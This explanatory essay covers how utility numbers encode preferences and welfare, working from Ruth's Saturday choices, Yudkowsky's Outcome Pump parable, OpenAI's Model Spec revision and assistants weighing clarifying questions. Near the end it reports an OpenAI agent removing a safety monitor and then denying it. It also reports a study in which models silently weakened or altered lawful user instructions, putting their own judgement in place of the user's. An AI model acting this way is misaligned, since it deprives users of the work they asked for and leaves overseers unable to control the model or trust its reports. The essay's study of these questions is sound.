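# Encoding human welfare as numerical outcome values: what utility assignments can and cannot capture

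## What it means to attach a number to an outcome

A utility assignment attaches a number to each possible outcome of a choice, so that a person, a government or a machine can compare the outcomes and choose between actions. Economists use such numbers to describe what people buy, health agencies use them to decide which medicines are worth the price, and programmers use them to guide the choices software makes. The subject belongs partly to decision theory, which studies how a person's beliefs and preferences should combine in a choice, and partly to welfare economics, which judges how good or bad policies are for the people they affect. Economists and philosophers have disagreed for more than a century about what the numbers measure. The term *outcome value* covers any number someone attaches to an outcome, whatever they want it to measure.

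### One Saturday, four outcomes

Suppose Ruth has a free Saturday. She can walk in the hills, visit a museum, or stay at home. The walk will be splendid if the day stays dry and miserable if it rains, but the weather makes no difference to the other two options. She therefore has three options and four possible outcomes: a dry walk, a museum visit, a day at home, and a wet walk.

An outcome is a description of how things turn out that includes everything that matters to the choice. If Ruth cares whether her sister comes along, "a dry walk" is too vague to be an outcome, because it covers two days that she would rank differently. Daniel Hausman writes in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* that he has no general preference between a cup of coffee and a bottle of beer, since it depends on whether he is eating cereal at seven in the morning or has just mowed the lawn on a hot afternoon.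 Leaving out such details can make reasonable choices look inconsistent. In an example from the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Emily hesitates between a red mug and a blue one, buys the red one more or less at random, and then turns down £1 to swap it for the blue. No pair of numbers for "red mug" and "blue mug" fits both choices, but we can find numbers that do if we describe the outcomes of the swap as "keeping the mug I own" and "giving up the mug I own".

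Ruth ranks her outcomes from best to worst: dry walk, museum, home, wet walk. This is her preference ordering, a ranking of options by one person, with ties allowed. Forecasters give an even chance of rain, so setting out for the hills could bring her the best outcome or the worst. Decision theorists call an option like this, which yields several outcomes with stated probabilities, a lottery. To compare the walk with the museum, Ruth needs to know more than the order of her outcomes. She also needs to know how much better the dry walk is than the museum, relative to how much worse the wet walk is than the museum.

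Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed a way to find out. The worst outcome gets 0 and the best gets 10. Ruth then says how likely dry weather would have to be for her to have no preference between risking the walk and going to the museum. If she answers 60 per cent, the museum gets 6, which is six tenths of the way up the scale. If her answer for a day at home is 30 per cent, home gets 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) applies the same method to three holiday destinations. Someone who has no preference between a sure trip to Bangkok and a three-quarters chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, places Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff.

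The numbers 0, 3, 6 and 10 are Ruth's utilities. A utility is a number that represents a preference ordering: the preferred outcome gets the higher number, and tied outcomes get the same one. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For the walk, with an even chance of rain, it is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

The museum's utility is 6, so Ruth should go to the museum. This follows directly from what she has already said, since she wanted a 60 per cent chance of dry weather and has 50. The numbers are more useful for options that nobody asked her about. If she could wait until morning, then walk if it is dry and stay at home if it rains, that plan would have an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 3 = 6.5, which is higher than the museum's. Whether one set of numbers fits all of a person's choices among lotteries depends on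 how consistent those choices are, and von Neumann and Morgenstern proved a theorem about the consistency required.

### What the numbers can and cannot carry

If Ruth had supplied only her ranking, any numbers that preserved its order would have worked. Hausman pictures a woman named Jill who writes her options on lined paper, with preferred options on higher rows and ties on the same row. She then numbers the rows however she likes, as long as higher rows get higher numbers. Utility in this sense is just the number of an option's row, not something Jill seeks or accumulates. Numbers form an ordinal scale when only their order has meaning. If someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, the values 3, 2 and 1 are correct, and *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* points out that 100, 0 and −8 are too.

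Ruth's answers about the weather determine more than the order of her utilities. They put the utilities on an interval scale, where the zero and the unit are arbitrary but differences between numbers can be compared, as with degrees Celsius. Changing all the numbers at once shows what information each scale carries. The table shows Ruth's four utilities squared and, separately, doubled with 5 added. Squaring keeps their order because none of them is negative.

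| Statement | Original: 0, 3, 6, 10 | Squared: 0, 9, 36, 100 | Doubled, plus 5: 5, 11, 17, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dry walk ranks above the museum | true | true | true |
| Home is as far above the wet walk as the museum is above home | true (3 and 3) | false (9 and 27) | true (6 and 6) |
| The museum beats a walk with an even chance of rain | true (6 against 5) | false (36 against 50) | true (17 against 15) |
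| The museum's number is twice home's | true (6 and 3) | false (36 and 9) | false (17 and 11) |

Squaring the utilities preserves only their ranking. If the numbers are ordinal, expected utility is useless as a guide, because two equally correct ways of numbering the same ranking can lead to opposite choices. Doubling the numbers and shifting them doesn't cause this problem. If every utility u becomes a × u + b, with a greater than zero, each option's expected utility becomes a times its old value, plus b, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the same option still has the highest expected utility.

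The last row of the table, "twice as good", fails under both changes, so it has no meaning on an ordinal or an interval scale. Similarly, 20 degrees Celsius looks like twice 10 degrees, but in Fahrenheit those temperatures are 68 and 50. An arm four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches, because length has a natural zero. Ruth's zero marks the wet walk only because that was the worst thing on her list, and if she had thought of a broken ankle, the zero would have gone there instead. Ratios between differences do keep their meaning on an interval scale, as the philosopher John Broome explains in *Lessons from economics*. If one gain is twice another on one version of the scale, it is twice the other on every version. Comparing Ruth's 6 with a friend's 6 would take further assumptions.

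### Three things called "utility"

Broome's *Utility* (1991) traces the word "utility" to Jeremy Bentham, who used it for an object's tendency to "produce benefit, advantage, pleasure, good, or happiness". Economists then came to use it for a quantity of pleasure. Around 1900 Irving Fisher and Vilfredo Pareto objected to this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Pareto argued that nobody could accurately measure pleasure, so social scientists should confine themselves to how people rank options. Economists kept the word for this new idea, and it now has at least three senses.

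A number attached to an outcome can summarize someone's preferences, as Ruth's numbers do. Such a summary is mistaken if Ruth does not rank her Saturdays that way. The number can also measure welfare, meaning how well a life goes for the person living it. A welfare figure can be mistaken even if it matches everything Ruth prefers, because she might be wrong about what is good for her. Or the number can be a score that a programmer has written into a machine. Route-planning software, for example, might score each route by its minutes and tolls and then pick the route with the best score. Because that score determines what the software will do and doesn't describe anybody, the only question is whether the programmer chose it well.

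From here on, "utility" means only a number that represents preferences. Many disputes about putting human welfare into numbers begin when someone confuses one sense of the word with another, and preference and welfare are the easiest to confuse. The museum visit, which got a 6, may be six tenths of the way from a wet walk to a dry one in how good the day would be for Ruth. Or it may be exactly halfway, and she wants better than even odds before she gives up a sure thing because she dislikes gambling with her Saturday. Both accounts fit her answers perfectly.

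Broome thinks economists often overlooked the second possibility because they used one word for both quantities. Their theory defines utility so that a person is neutral about risks to her utility. She need not be neutral about risks to her welfare, but calling welfare "utility" as well makes it seem that she must be. A certain hour of something worthwhile, for example, may well be better for her than a coin toss between two hours and none. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow observed that one could square von Neumann and Morgenstern's numbers and describe the same behaviour by saying that people maximise the expected square root. He concluded that the original scale is convenient but has "nothing to do with welfare considerations". The economist John Harsanyi disagreed, holding that the numbers show how much importance people attach to their various needs and so have a proper place in ethics. Broome thinks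 this argument depends on the word "utility" itself. He seems to be right, because the answers to the lottery questions reflect both importance and attitude to risk, and we cannot separate the two from the answers alone.

### What makes a life go well

Judging how far preferences can diverge from welfare requires some idea of what welfare is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the phrase "good for" to distinguish welfare from other kinds of value. A gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people it reaches, without necessarily being good for the giver. Philosophers usually group theories of welfare into three kinds.

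Hedonists hold that a person's welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain in her life. Bentham measured a pleasure by its intensity and duration, which makes the account look well suited to numbers. It is also hard to see how something could benefit a person who never enjoys it. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974). The machine would give you whatever experiences you liked best, such as writing a great novel, and you would never know you were plugged in. Nozick thought plugging in would be a big mistake, which suggests something besides experience matters. Hedonists can answer that people get more pleasure when they value activities for their own sake, so our reluctance to plug in may be a useful habit of mind that tells us little about welfare.

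On the desire account, life goes well for people to the extent that they get what they want. They need not feel fulfilled when they get it, as Chris Heathwood (2014) notes in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*. Economists came to favour this account in the twentieth century, partly because choices are easier to observe than feelings. One problem is that people can want things that are bad for them. Heathwood imagines longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has developed a severe allergy to cherries. Many defenders reply that only the desires of a fully informed person count. But John Rawls described a gifted person whose aim in life is to count blades of grass, and more information might not change that aim. Heathwood prefers to leave the account unchanged and say that eating the pie is good in itself for the person who wants it, but bad overall because the illness will frustrate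 many later desires.

Objective list theorists hold that things such as friendship and knowledge are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Critics find this high-handed. One reply is that these goods benefit only people who also want or enjoy them, and another is to add autonomy to the list. This account of welfare is also the hardest to turn into a single number, because a bare list doesn't specify how much friendship makes up for a given amount of pain. Anyone who wants a total has to supply the weights.

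### The last slice of pizza

Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, gives a small example of self-sacrifice. You and a good friend both badly want the last slice of pizza. Eating it would do you no harm, but you tell a white lie, that you couldn't eat another thing, and your friend takes it. You crave the slice all evening, yet you would not change your choice, because you think it was right and selfless.

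Suppose you let your friend eat the slice, even though you would be better off eating it yourself. A utility assignment that represents your preferences has to give the higher number to the outcome in which your friend eats it, for example 1 for "my friend eats it" and 0 for "I eat it". These numbers represent your preferences correctly, but anyone who reads them as amounts of your welfare gets the order backwards.

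Defenders of the desire account have to explain this, since on the simplest version you got what you most wanted and so did best for yourself. Henry Sidgwick proposed to count only what a person desires for himself. Heathwood thinks this excludes too much: if you deeply want your team to win, the win is good for you, though the desire is not about you. He instead distinguishes being disposed to act to get a thing, for whatever reason, from finding the thing appealing, and holds that only the second kind of wanting bears on welfare. The slice appealed to you, and you gave it up for a reason that moved you without appealing to you in the same way. If Heathwood is right, we cannot infer people's welfare from their choices even if welfare depends entirely on desires, because either kind of wanting is enough to make a person act.

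## The burning-building wish and the limits of a written score

A route planner that scores each route by time and tolls leaves out nearly everything its users care about. This does little harm, because every option is an ordinary drive along an existing road. The same kind of score is much riskier in a machine that can bring about outcomes its user never thought of. *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes such a machine. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of very capable AI, but the machine in his essay is not an AI and has no mind.

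### How the score steers events

An elderly woman is trapped in a burning building. Her son uses a wheelchair and cannot go in after her, and nobody is near enough to hear him shout. In his pocket he has an Outcome Pump, a device containing a tiny time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs. It cannot break the laws of physics, and it fails mechanically if the chosen outcome is too improbable. Its user steers events by setting the probability of a reset for each outcome.

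Take a fair coin, and suppose the pump resets time with a probability of 99 per cent if the coin lands heads and 1 per cent if it lands tails. Heads then survives one time in a hundred and tails ninety-nine times in a hundred, so the odds go from 1:1 to 99:1 in favour of tails. In general, if an outcome has probability p without the pump and reset probability r, its probability with the pump is proportional to

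p × (1 − r).

A user who wants as much of something as possible can make the reset probability r fall as the amount rises. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine spits out money, and r is 99.999999 per cent for $10 and 99.99999 per cent for $100, which makes the larger sum ten times as likely to survive. Both probabilities are close to 1 so that larger sums can be many times more likely to survive than smaller ones. If $10 survived half the time, a larger sum could be at most twice as likely to survive.

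The pump does not accept requests in English, but it has scanners and pattern-matching software. The son holds up a photograph of his mother's head and shoulders, uses the software to identify the rest of her body, and scores each future by her distance from the centre of the building. The farther away she ends up, the lower the chance of a reset. When he presses Enter, the gas main explodes and throws her shattered body high into the air.

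Yudkowsky gives no figures for the fire, so the ones in the table are illustrative. They are based on the assumption that each extra 10 metres makes a future ten times as likely to survive.

| Outcome | Written score (metres from the centre) | Chance without the pump | Chance with the pump | Chance with explosions ruled out | What the son wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fireman carries her out | 40 | 0.001% | 0.001% | 1% | By far the best: she is safe |
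| An explosion throws her out | 100 | 0.0001% | 99.9% | 0% | Terrible: she dies, and others may too |
| She falls from a window | 20 | 10% | 0.1% | 91% | Terrible: she dies |
| She is still inside | 0 | 90% | 0.01% | 8% | Terrible: she dies |

On these figures, an explosion starts with a one-in-a-million probability. Its 100 metres multiply its weight by ten billion, which makes it almost certain.

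### Patching the score

The son's obvious repair is to rule out explosions by setting a reset probability of almost 1 for any future in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume. In Yudkowsky's story, his mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

The table shows how this can happen even though the amended score puts the fireman first. Nobody has called the fire brigade, so before the score is applied, a fall is 10,000 times as likely as a rescue, and the fireman's extra 20 metres raise the relative odds of a rescue only 100-fold. A score can therefore rank the best outcome first and still lead to a death. The sizes of the gaps between scores also matter, as they did when Ruth weighed a walk against the museum, and a distance in metres doesn't measure how much worse it is to die than to be rescued.

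The son could word his wish more carefully and still lose his mother. Yudkowsky drafts such a wish in the style of the Open-Source Wish Project, whose wish for immortality reads like a legal contract. He defines "mother" as the woman who gave birth to the wisher and shares half his genes, and wishes for her to be moved outside the boundaries of the nearest burning building. He then rules out exploding the building, making the walls crumble so that the building no longer has boundaries, and waiting until the fire is over for a rescue worker to take out the body. Each exclusion blocks a disaster that somebody had already thought of, but the wish still allows the fatal fall from the window.

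Scoring his original goal, his mother's survival, would help. But a future in which she survives with horrible burns would then score as well as one in which she is unhurt, so the score needs a term for her health. A giant purple monster could then carry her out uninjured but traumatised, so the score also needs a term for her state of mind. Even then, a wormhole might drop her, calm and healthy, on a desert island where she never sees her family again.

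The score also has to account for other lives. Most people would accept the death of the family dog if a car hit it while it was running to alert a fireman, though they would rather it lived. They would not want to swap another person's life for the mother's. Yudkowsky then asks about a convicted murderer, two murderers, every surviving copy of a Bach fugue, and whether it matters that she would die of an illness in eighteen months anyway. For each of these, the son has to add a term to the score and decide how much of it he would trade for everything already there.

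### Why the regret button fails

The pump has an Emergency Regret Button on its side as a safeguard. Every score includes a huge negative value for futures in which the user presses it, which makes the probability of a reset nearly 1. The son cannot remember ever pressing it, because futures in which he does so almost never happen. After the explosion he reaches for the button, and a flaming beam drops out of the sky and kills him.

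The penalty applies to pressing a button, but he needs a penalty on the events he would regret. It eliminates futures in which he is horrified and presses the button, but not those in which he is horrified and something stops him from pressing it.

Suppose that, under the original score, one explosion in a hundred disables him before he can reach the button. The safeguard removes the other ninety-nine and nearly all the falls from the window, because a fall leaves him free to press the button. Explosions that disable him then make up about 99 per cent of the remaining futures. The button would protect him only if he could always press it when he regretted an outcome, and the pump searches the futures in which he can't.

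### The argument from complexity

The essay is a parable, and Yudkowsky does not number his premises. One way to set out the argument is this:

1. People judge outcomes by many different values, which do not reduce to a single one such as happiness.
2. A powerful machine can reach a high score by routes that nobody foresaw, so nobody can know in advance which of those values will matter.
3. If a score omits a value that turns out to matter, the machine may sacrifice that value for a higher score.
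4. A score is therefore safe only if it includes all the values by which its user would judge the result.
5. A full statement of those values is finite, but long.
6. Therefore no short score is safe.

Yudkowsky puts the conclusion more memorably: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

"Long" here refers to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest message or computer program that fully describes something. A million digits that repeat 01 have low complexity because a one-line program can print them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have high complexity because no description is much shorter than the list itself. Yudkowsky claims that the complexity of a person's judgements about outcomes is finite, because the brain is finite, but not small. He doesn't estimate it, and his support for premise 5 consists of the cases about the dog,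 the murderers and the fugue.

Premise 2 has some support from outside the parable. Some early biologists thought that natural selection favouring small groups would lead animals to restrain their breeding. When researchers imposed such selection in the laboratory, the result was cannibalism, especially of immature females. The biologists had considered only the solutions they would have used themselves. Similarly, "get my mother out of the building" sounds safe to people because it would never occur to them to blow the building up. But the premise depends on how powerful the machine is. Yudkowsky allows for genies that are harmless because they are not very powerful or intelligent, and a route planner is one of these.

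How long a description has to be also depends on what its reader can already work out. Yudkowsky compares the patched wish to an arithmetic program whose author enters sums one at a time (15 + 15 = 30, 15 + 16 = 31) and never writes the rule for addition. The son rejects the plan to explode the building because he foresees that his mother would die; his brain contains no stored sentence about exploding buildings. A machine that shared all his standards would need no list of patches. He could tell it "I wish for you to do what I should wish for", though Yudkowsky thinks even this would be superfluous.

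### Judging well and being guided by the judgement

Once language models could discuss burning buildings sensibly, some readers took the essay for a failed prediction. In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note at the top saying that neither he nor MIRI had ever claimed that a superintelligent machine would find human values hard to understand or predict. The essay is about how complex those values are, which affects how much someone has to build into such a machine's goals.

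Matthew Barnett had made a different objection the previous October, in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He accepts that MIRI expected machines to understand human values. But he argues that its researchers had treated it as hard to produce a function that people could use, one that takes any outcome and openly returns its value. Understanding alone does not provide this, because a machine that understands might lie or stay silent. As evidence he cites a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI discussed the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a fictional picture of AI.

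Barnett thinks GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, had gone a long way towards solving that problem. When asked whether an outcome was good or bad, it answered about as reliably as an average person, and it generally did what people meant rather than what they literally typed. He argued that people could soon use a model's answers as the score, though he did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values.

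If the son's pump used a language model to rate a description of each future, instead of measuring distance, the model would give low ratings to the explosion, the fall and the desert island without anyone having listed them. The son would have to write only one sentence of the score himself. Nobody would have to write out the long description of what people value, and Barnett seems right that this removes much of the difficulty the parable illustrates. It does not refute premise 5, because the long description still exists inside the model, which learned it from an enormous quantity of human writing. On Barnett's view, the complexity of values shows only that machines must learn them, and is little evidence of how hard it is to make AI safe.

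Under Barnett's post, Yudkowsky replied that getting something into an AI's preferences is different from getting it into the AI's predictions. A MIRI passage that Barnett quotes illustrates the difference by noting that people know natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, and this knowledge does not make them abhor contraceptives. Another critic pointed out that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers what's good" is also a short instruction, and it solves nothing. Barnett's defenders answered that a stranger on the phone lacks the context of the decision, while a language model could be part of the machine's own reasoning.

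That answer deals with the telephone but leaves two problems unsolved. A powerful machine that seeks high ratings may find futures that the model mistakenly rates highly, much as the pump found futures in which the son could not press his button. A system may also contain good judgement but act on something else. One participant asked how anybody could tell whether a model has human preferences or merely predicts them, and nobody in the exchange produced a test that both sides accepted.

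In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) has since reported that in newer models, the part that converses, apologises and seems to want to obey did not appear to be in charge of the part that writes code. He compares the conversational part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador in Moscow in 1941, who apparently believed the reassurances he delivered and learned of the invasion only hours before it began. This is one user's impression, supported by an analogy. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, gives a more concrete case. OpenAI disclosed in October that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Presumably the same model would have said no if asked in conversation whether an agent should do that.

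### Written values in place of a score

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document in ordinary English that sets out how the company's models should read instructions. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI announced a revision in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The revision centres on five values, which it does not turn into a formula: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Like Yudkowsky, OpenAI starts from the difficulty that instructions do not cover every situation. It concludes that models need to understand the intentions and values behind them.

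*OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant, having told it in another conversation that she is pregnant. ChatGPT should leave the pregnancy out of the message, although she never asked it to. A score for persuasiveness might well be higher if the message mentioned the pregnancy, since it is an excellent reason to change restaurants. A few pages of English can deal with cases like this because the model has already learned a great deal about colleagues, pregnancy and confidences. In that respect, the Spec applies Barnett's point.

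The revision also guards against the opposite mistake. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces the person's judgement with its own. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he may regret it, but it should not treat its forecast of his regret as his decision. Unlike the pump, the model can ask when it is uncertain what he wants.

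Written values do not specify how to trade one value against another, which numbers would settle, well or badly. Mowshowitz notes that the five values often conflict, and he complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. A score that included both the mother and the dog would have to fix how much risk to one is worth the life of the other. Under the Spec, a model has to weigh such things case by case, and its users cannot look up the result beforehand. Developers still use scores in training, partly through reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that its behaviour earns higher numerical rewards, and a badly chosen reward can still teach it the wrong thing. According to Constantin, OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec.

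There is also some evidence of what goes wrong when models trust their own judgement too much. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) tested 15 models on 145 clear, lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often a model weakened or altered the request without saying so. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2 did this most often, on 42.8 and 29.7 per cent of the prompts respectively. The other 13 models averaged 5.8 per cent, although OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol reached 12.4 per cent.

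These rates do not show whether the cause is each company's written guidance or some other part of training. Some of the changes may have been improvements, but the users had no chance to decide that. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the changes Claude had made, the model admitted in about three quarters of the cases that it had substituted its own judgement. A model could have avoided this by writing the draft as requested and listing its suggested changes separately.

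## How an assistant uses outcome values to interpret an unclear instruction

When an assistant does not know what its user wants, it can ask, but a question takes some of the user's time, so the assistant needs a way to judge whether the answer will be worth that time. Decision theorists use the same kind of calculation that Ruth used for her Saturday, except that the assistant is uncertain about the user's utilities instead of the weather.

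### Two readings of "be generous"

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a refund request to study how a machine can help a person whose priorities it doesn't know. A customer tells an online shop that something he bought is defective and asks for his money back. The employee handling the complaint can refund him at once, refuse, or have him send the product back for inspection, which costs €2 in postage. Her best choice depends on facts, such as whether the product is broken and whether the customer is lying, and on how much she cares about the money and the shop's returns policy. Her software assistant has to learn these priorities from her choices.

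Suppose Marta tells the assistant to "be generous with complaints" before going into a meeting. A customer then asks for a €20 refund on a kettle but has no proof that it is faulty. Marta may have meant that the shop should pay when in doubt, or that the assistant should be patient and friendly while following the returns policy, which requires proof. Each reading is a candidate utility function, a set of utilities that Marta might have. The table gives invented utilities for these readings, with a loss of 1 for interrupting her. It leaves out inspecting the kettle, which could show whether it is faulty but not what Marta meant.

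| Action | Refund reading (probability 0.6) | Courtesy reading (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 10 | −12 | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−12) = 1.2 |
| Refuse politely | −6 | 4 | 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 4 = −2 |
| Ask Marta, then do as she wishes | 10 − 1 = 9 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 3 = 6.6 |

The assistant should interrupt the meeting. If it couldn't reach her, it should refund.

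Marta's instruction is evidence about which utilities she has. Suppose most managers want to keep the returns policy, so that before she spoke, the odds that she wanted refunds were 1 to 2. If a manager who wants refunds is three times as likely to choose these words as one who wants only courtesy, the odds become 3 to 2, a probability of 0.6. But if Marta tells every new assistant to "be generous", whatever she wants, her words are no evidence. In the mathematics of *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), what a machine can learn from a person's action likewise depends on how that person would have acted if she had wanted something else.

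### When a question pays

Without an answer, the assistant's best option is worth 1.2. With one, it can expect 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 4 = 7.6, before subtracting any utility lost by asking. The difference, 6.4, is the value of the information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that an assistant should pick the question whose value most exceeds the utility lost by asking it, and should act at once if no question is worth that loss. The value of the information can't be negative, because whatever Marta answers, the assistant can still do what it would have done without asking.

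The 6.4 also has a simpler explanation. An assistant that was going to refund gains from Marta's answer only if she meant courtesy. The probability of that is 0.4, and the answer then saves the 16 points between refunding (−12) and refusing (4). So take the action the assistant would choose without asking, and let L be how far it falls short of the best action under a given reading. If the answer would settle which reading is right, asking pays when

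p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … > c,

where each p is the probability of a reading and c is the cost of the question. With 16 points at stake and a cost of 1, the assistant should ask unless it is about 94 per cent sure what Marta meant.

A question about an uncertain detail is worthwhile only if the answer could change the decision. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, describe a sweet manufacturer planning a blend from records with outdated prices. Correcting the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so the planner loses nothing by not asking about it. Correcting the price of maltose changes the best recipe, so that price is worth asking about.

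The loss from a mistake depends partly on whether someone can correct it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that compares asking first with acting and waiting for a correction. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, an assistant using the method asked fewer questions, and the total number of questions and corrections was also lower. Marta's assistant could likewise ask fewer questions if she were able to cancel a refund the next morning.

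### The same preferences in a smaller unit

Now divide the courtesy reading's utilities by ten, so that refunding is worth −1.2 and refusing 0.4. Because the unit is arbitrary, these numbers represent exactly the same preferences. The sums come out differently:

- refunding: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−1.2) = 5.52
- refusing: 0.6 × (−6) + 0.4 × 0.4 = −3.44
- asking: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.4 − 1 = 5.16

The assistant now refunds without asking. A mistaken refund loses 1.6 points instead of 16, so the expected loss from refunding is 0.4 × 1.6 = 0.64 points, which is less than asking would lose.

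Adding a constant to one reading's utilities would not have changed the assistant's choice, since every action's expected utility would have changed by the same amount. But the assistant does need a common unit to compare a gain under one reading with a loss under the other. It cannot get that unit from Marta's preferences, however well it knows them, because changing the unit of a reading's utilities leaves the preferences under that reading the same. The preference data that Benavoli and colleagues use are even less informative because, as they point out, a machine can learn only the order of a person's utilities from such data.

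The same difficulty arises between people and between moral theories. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers a machine that is unsure which ethical theory is right and averages the values they assign. If one theory's values are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second theory's numbers are a million times larger and dominate the average.

The example keeps the penalty for asking at 1 while shrinking the other utilities in the courtesy reading. If that penalty represents Marta's lost time, it is one of her utilities and should shrink too. Dividing by ten then makes asking worth 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 5.52, exactly the same as refunding. Dividing by twenty makes refunding better, at 5.76 to 5.46. The assistant therefore still stops asking, but the unit has to shrink further first.

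Researchers fix the unit in several ways. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues score how well an action serves each possible intention from 0 to 1. This prevents anyone from giving an interpretation more weight by choosing a smaller unit, but it also means that serving any intention perfectly counts the same, even if some intentions matter more. If "be generous" might also have meant "sign off with first names", a wrong signature would count as heavily as a wrong refund.

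A related method scores each reading's worst available option 0 and its best 1. In Marta's case both readings span 16 points, so the penalty for asking becomes 1/16, and the assistant asks. Suppose the shop's software adds a new option, a refund plus a €150 voucher, worth 0 on the refund reading's original scale and −156 on the courtesy reading's. This widens the courtesy scale, so an ordinary refund now scores 0.9 on it. Refunding then has an expected value of 0.96 and asking 0.94, so adding an option the assistant would never choose leads it to refund without asking.

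Designers can also set utilities by hand. Dong and colleagues give a correct guess in an animal game a utility of 1 and a correct medical diagnosis a utility of 10. This is sensible, and anyone who disagrees with the ratio can see which number to change. But the researchers chose the ratio using their own judgement and did not derive it from anyone's preferences.

Benavoli and colleagues suggest making the penalty for asking proportional to the absolute value of the status quo's utility. The penalty then scales with the unit of utility, but it also depends on where zero is set, which is just as arbitrary. If refusing is the status quo, adding 6 to every utility in the refund reading raises the utility of refusing to 0, so the penalty for asking under that reading is also 0. The proposal also doesn't settle how to compare utilities between the two readings.

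Their model of human error offers a better clue. They assume that people choose wrongly more often when two options are close in utility, relative to a fixed amount of random noise. With noise of size 1 on each option, a person for whom refusing is 16 points better than refunding almost never chooses wrongly, while a person for whom refusing is only 1.6 points better does so about 13 per cent of the time. Marta's record of mistakes could therefore indicate how much she has at stake, but only if she would be equally careful whichever reading is right, because a distracted manager who cares a great deal could make as many mistakes as an attentive one who hardly cares.

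Giving up averages does not by itself remove the need for a common scale. Tang and colleagues value a fact without using probabilities, by looking for the plan whose worst shortfall is smallest. In the original example, refunding could fall 16 points short and asking only 1, so the assistant asks. Dividing the courtesy utilities by twenty reduces the worst shortfall from refunding to 0.8, so the assistant refunds. Their tasks mostly avoid this problem because the conditions change while the objective, such as distance driven, stays the same. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) replaces the average over theories with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops extreme values, but it also assumes that all the theories share a scale. An assistant that followed the most likely reading would need no common scale, but it would refund at a probability of 0.6 even if a wrong refund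 would ruin the shop.

For ordinary instructions, the most promising remedy is to measure the stakes of both readings in something that is worth the same under either. Suppose Marta would give up sixteen minutes to prevent a wrong refusal if she meant refunds, and the same to prevent a wrong refund if she meant courtesy. The stakes are then equal, provided a minute is worth as much to her in both cases. This assumption is reasonable, since what she meant about complaints has little to do with how busy she is. It is much weaker when the readings reflect different views of what matters in life. "Do what's best for my father" could mean keeping him comfortable or keeping him alive as long as possible, and a minute or a euro may not be worth the same to someone who means the first as to someone who means the second.

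### Assistance games

Marta and her software are playing what researchers call an assistance game. A human and a machine act in turn and share one utility function, but only the human knows what it is. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a version called "cooperative inverse reinforcement learning". Benavoli and colleagues state three principles for such a machine: its only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain about those preferences, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

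In their version, the machine has a proposed action, such as refusing a refund that Marta would have granted. It can carry out the action, leave things as they are, or defer to Marta, who can then let it go ahead or switch it off. They model her as someone who sometimes errs, in the way described above, and prove when deferring is the machine's best option, assuming at first that messaging her has no downside.

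| | The human never errs | The human sometimes errs |
|---|---|---|
| The machine is certain of her utilities | Deferring is as good as the better of the other two moves | Deferring is never best |
| The machine is uncertain | Deferring is always best | Deferring is best if what she knows outweighs her mistakes |

The same trade-off appears in the refund example. If Marta gives the wrong answer with probability e, and each mistake loses 16 points, asking is worth 6.6 − 16e. This is better than refunding at once as long as she errs less than about 34 per cent of the time. If the assistant were certain she wanted refunds, refunding would be worth 10 and asking 9 − 16e, so it would not ask even if she never erred. The same is true of any machine that is certain what a human wants, as long as sending a message loses points.

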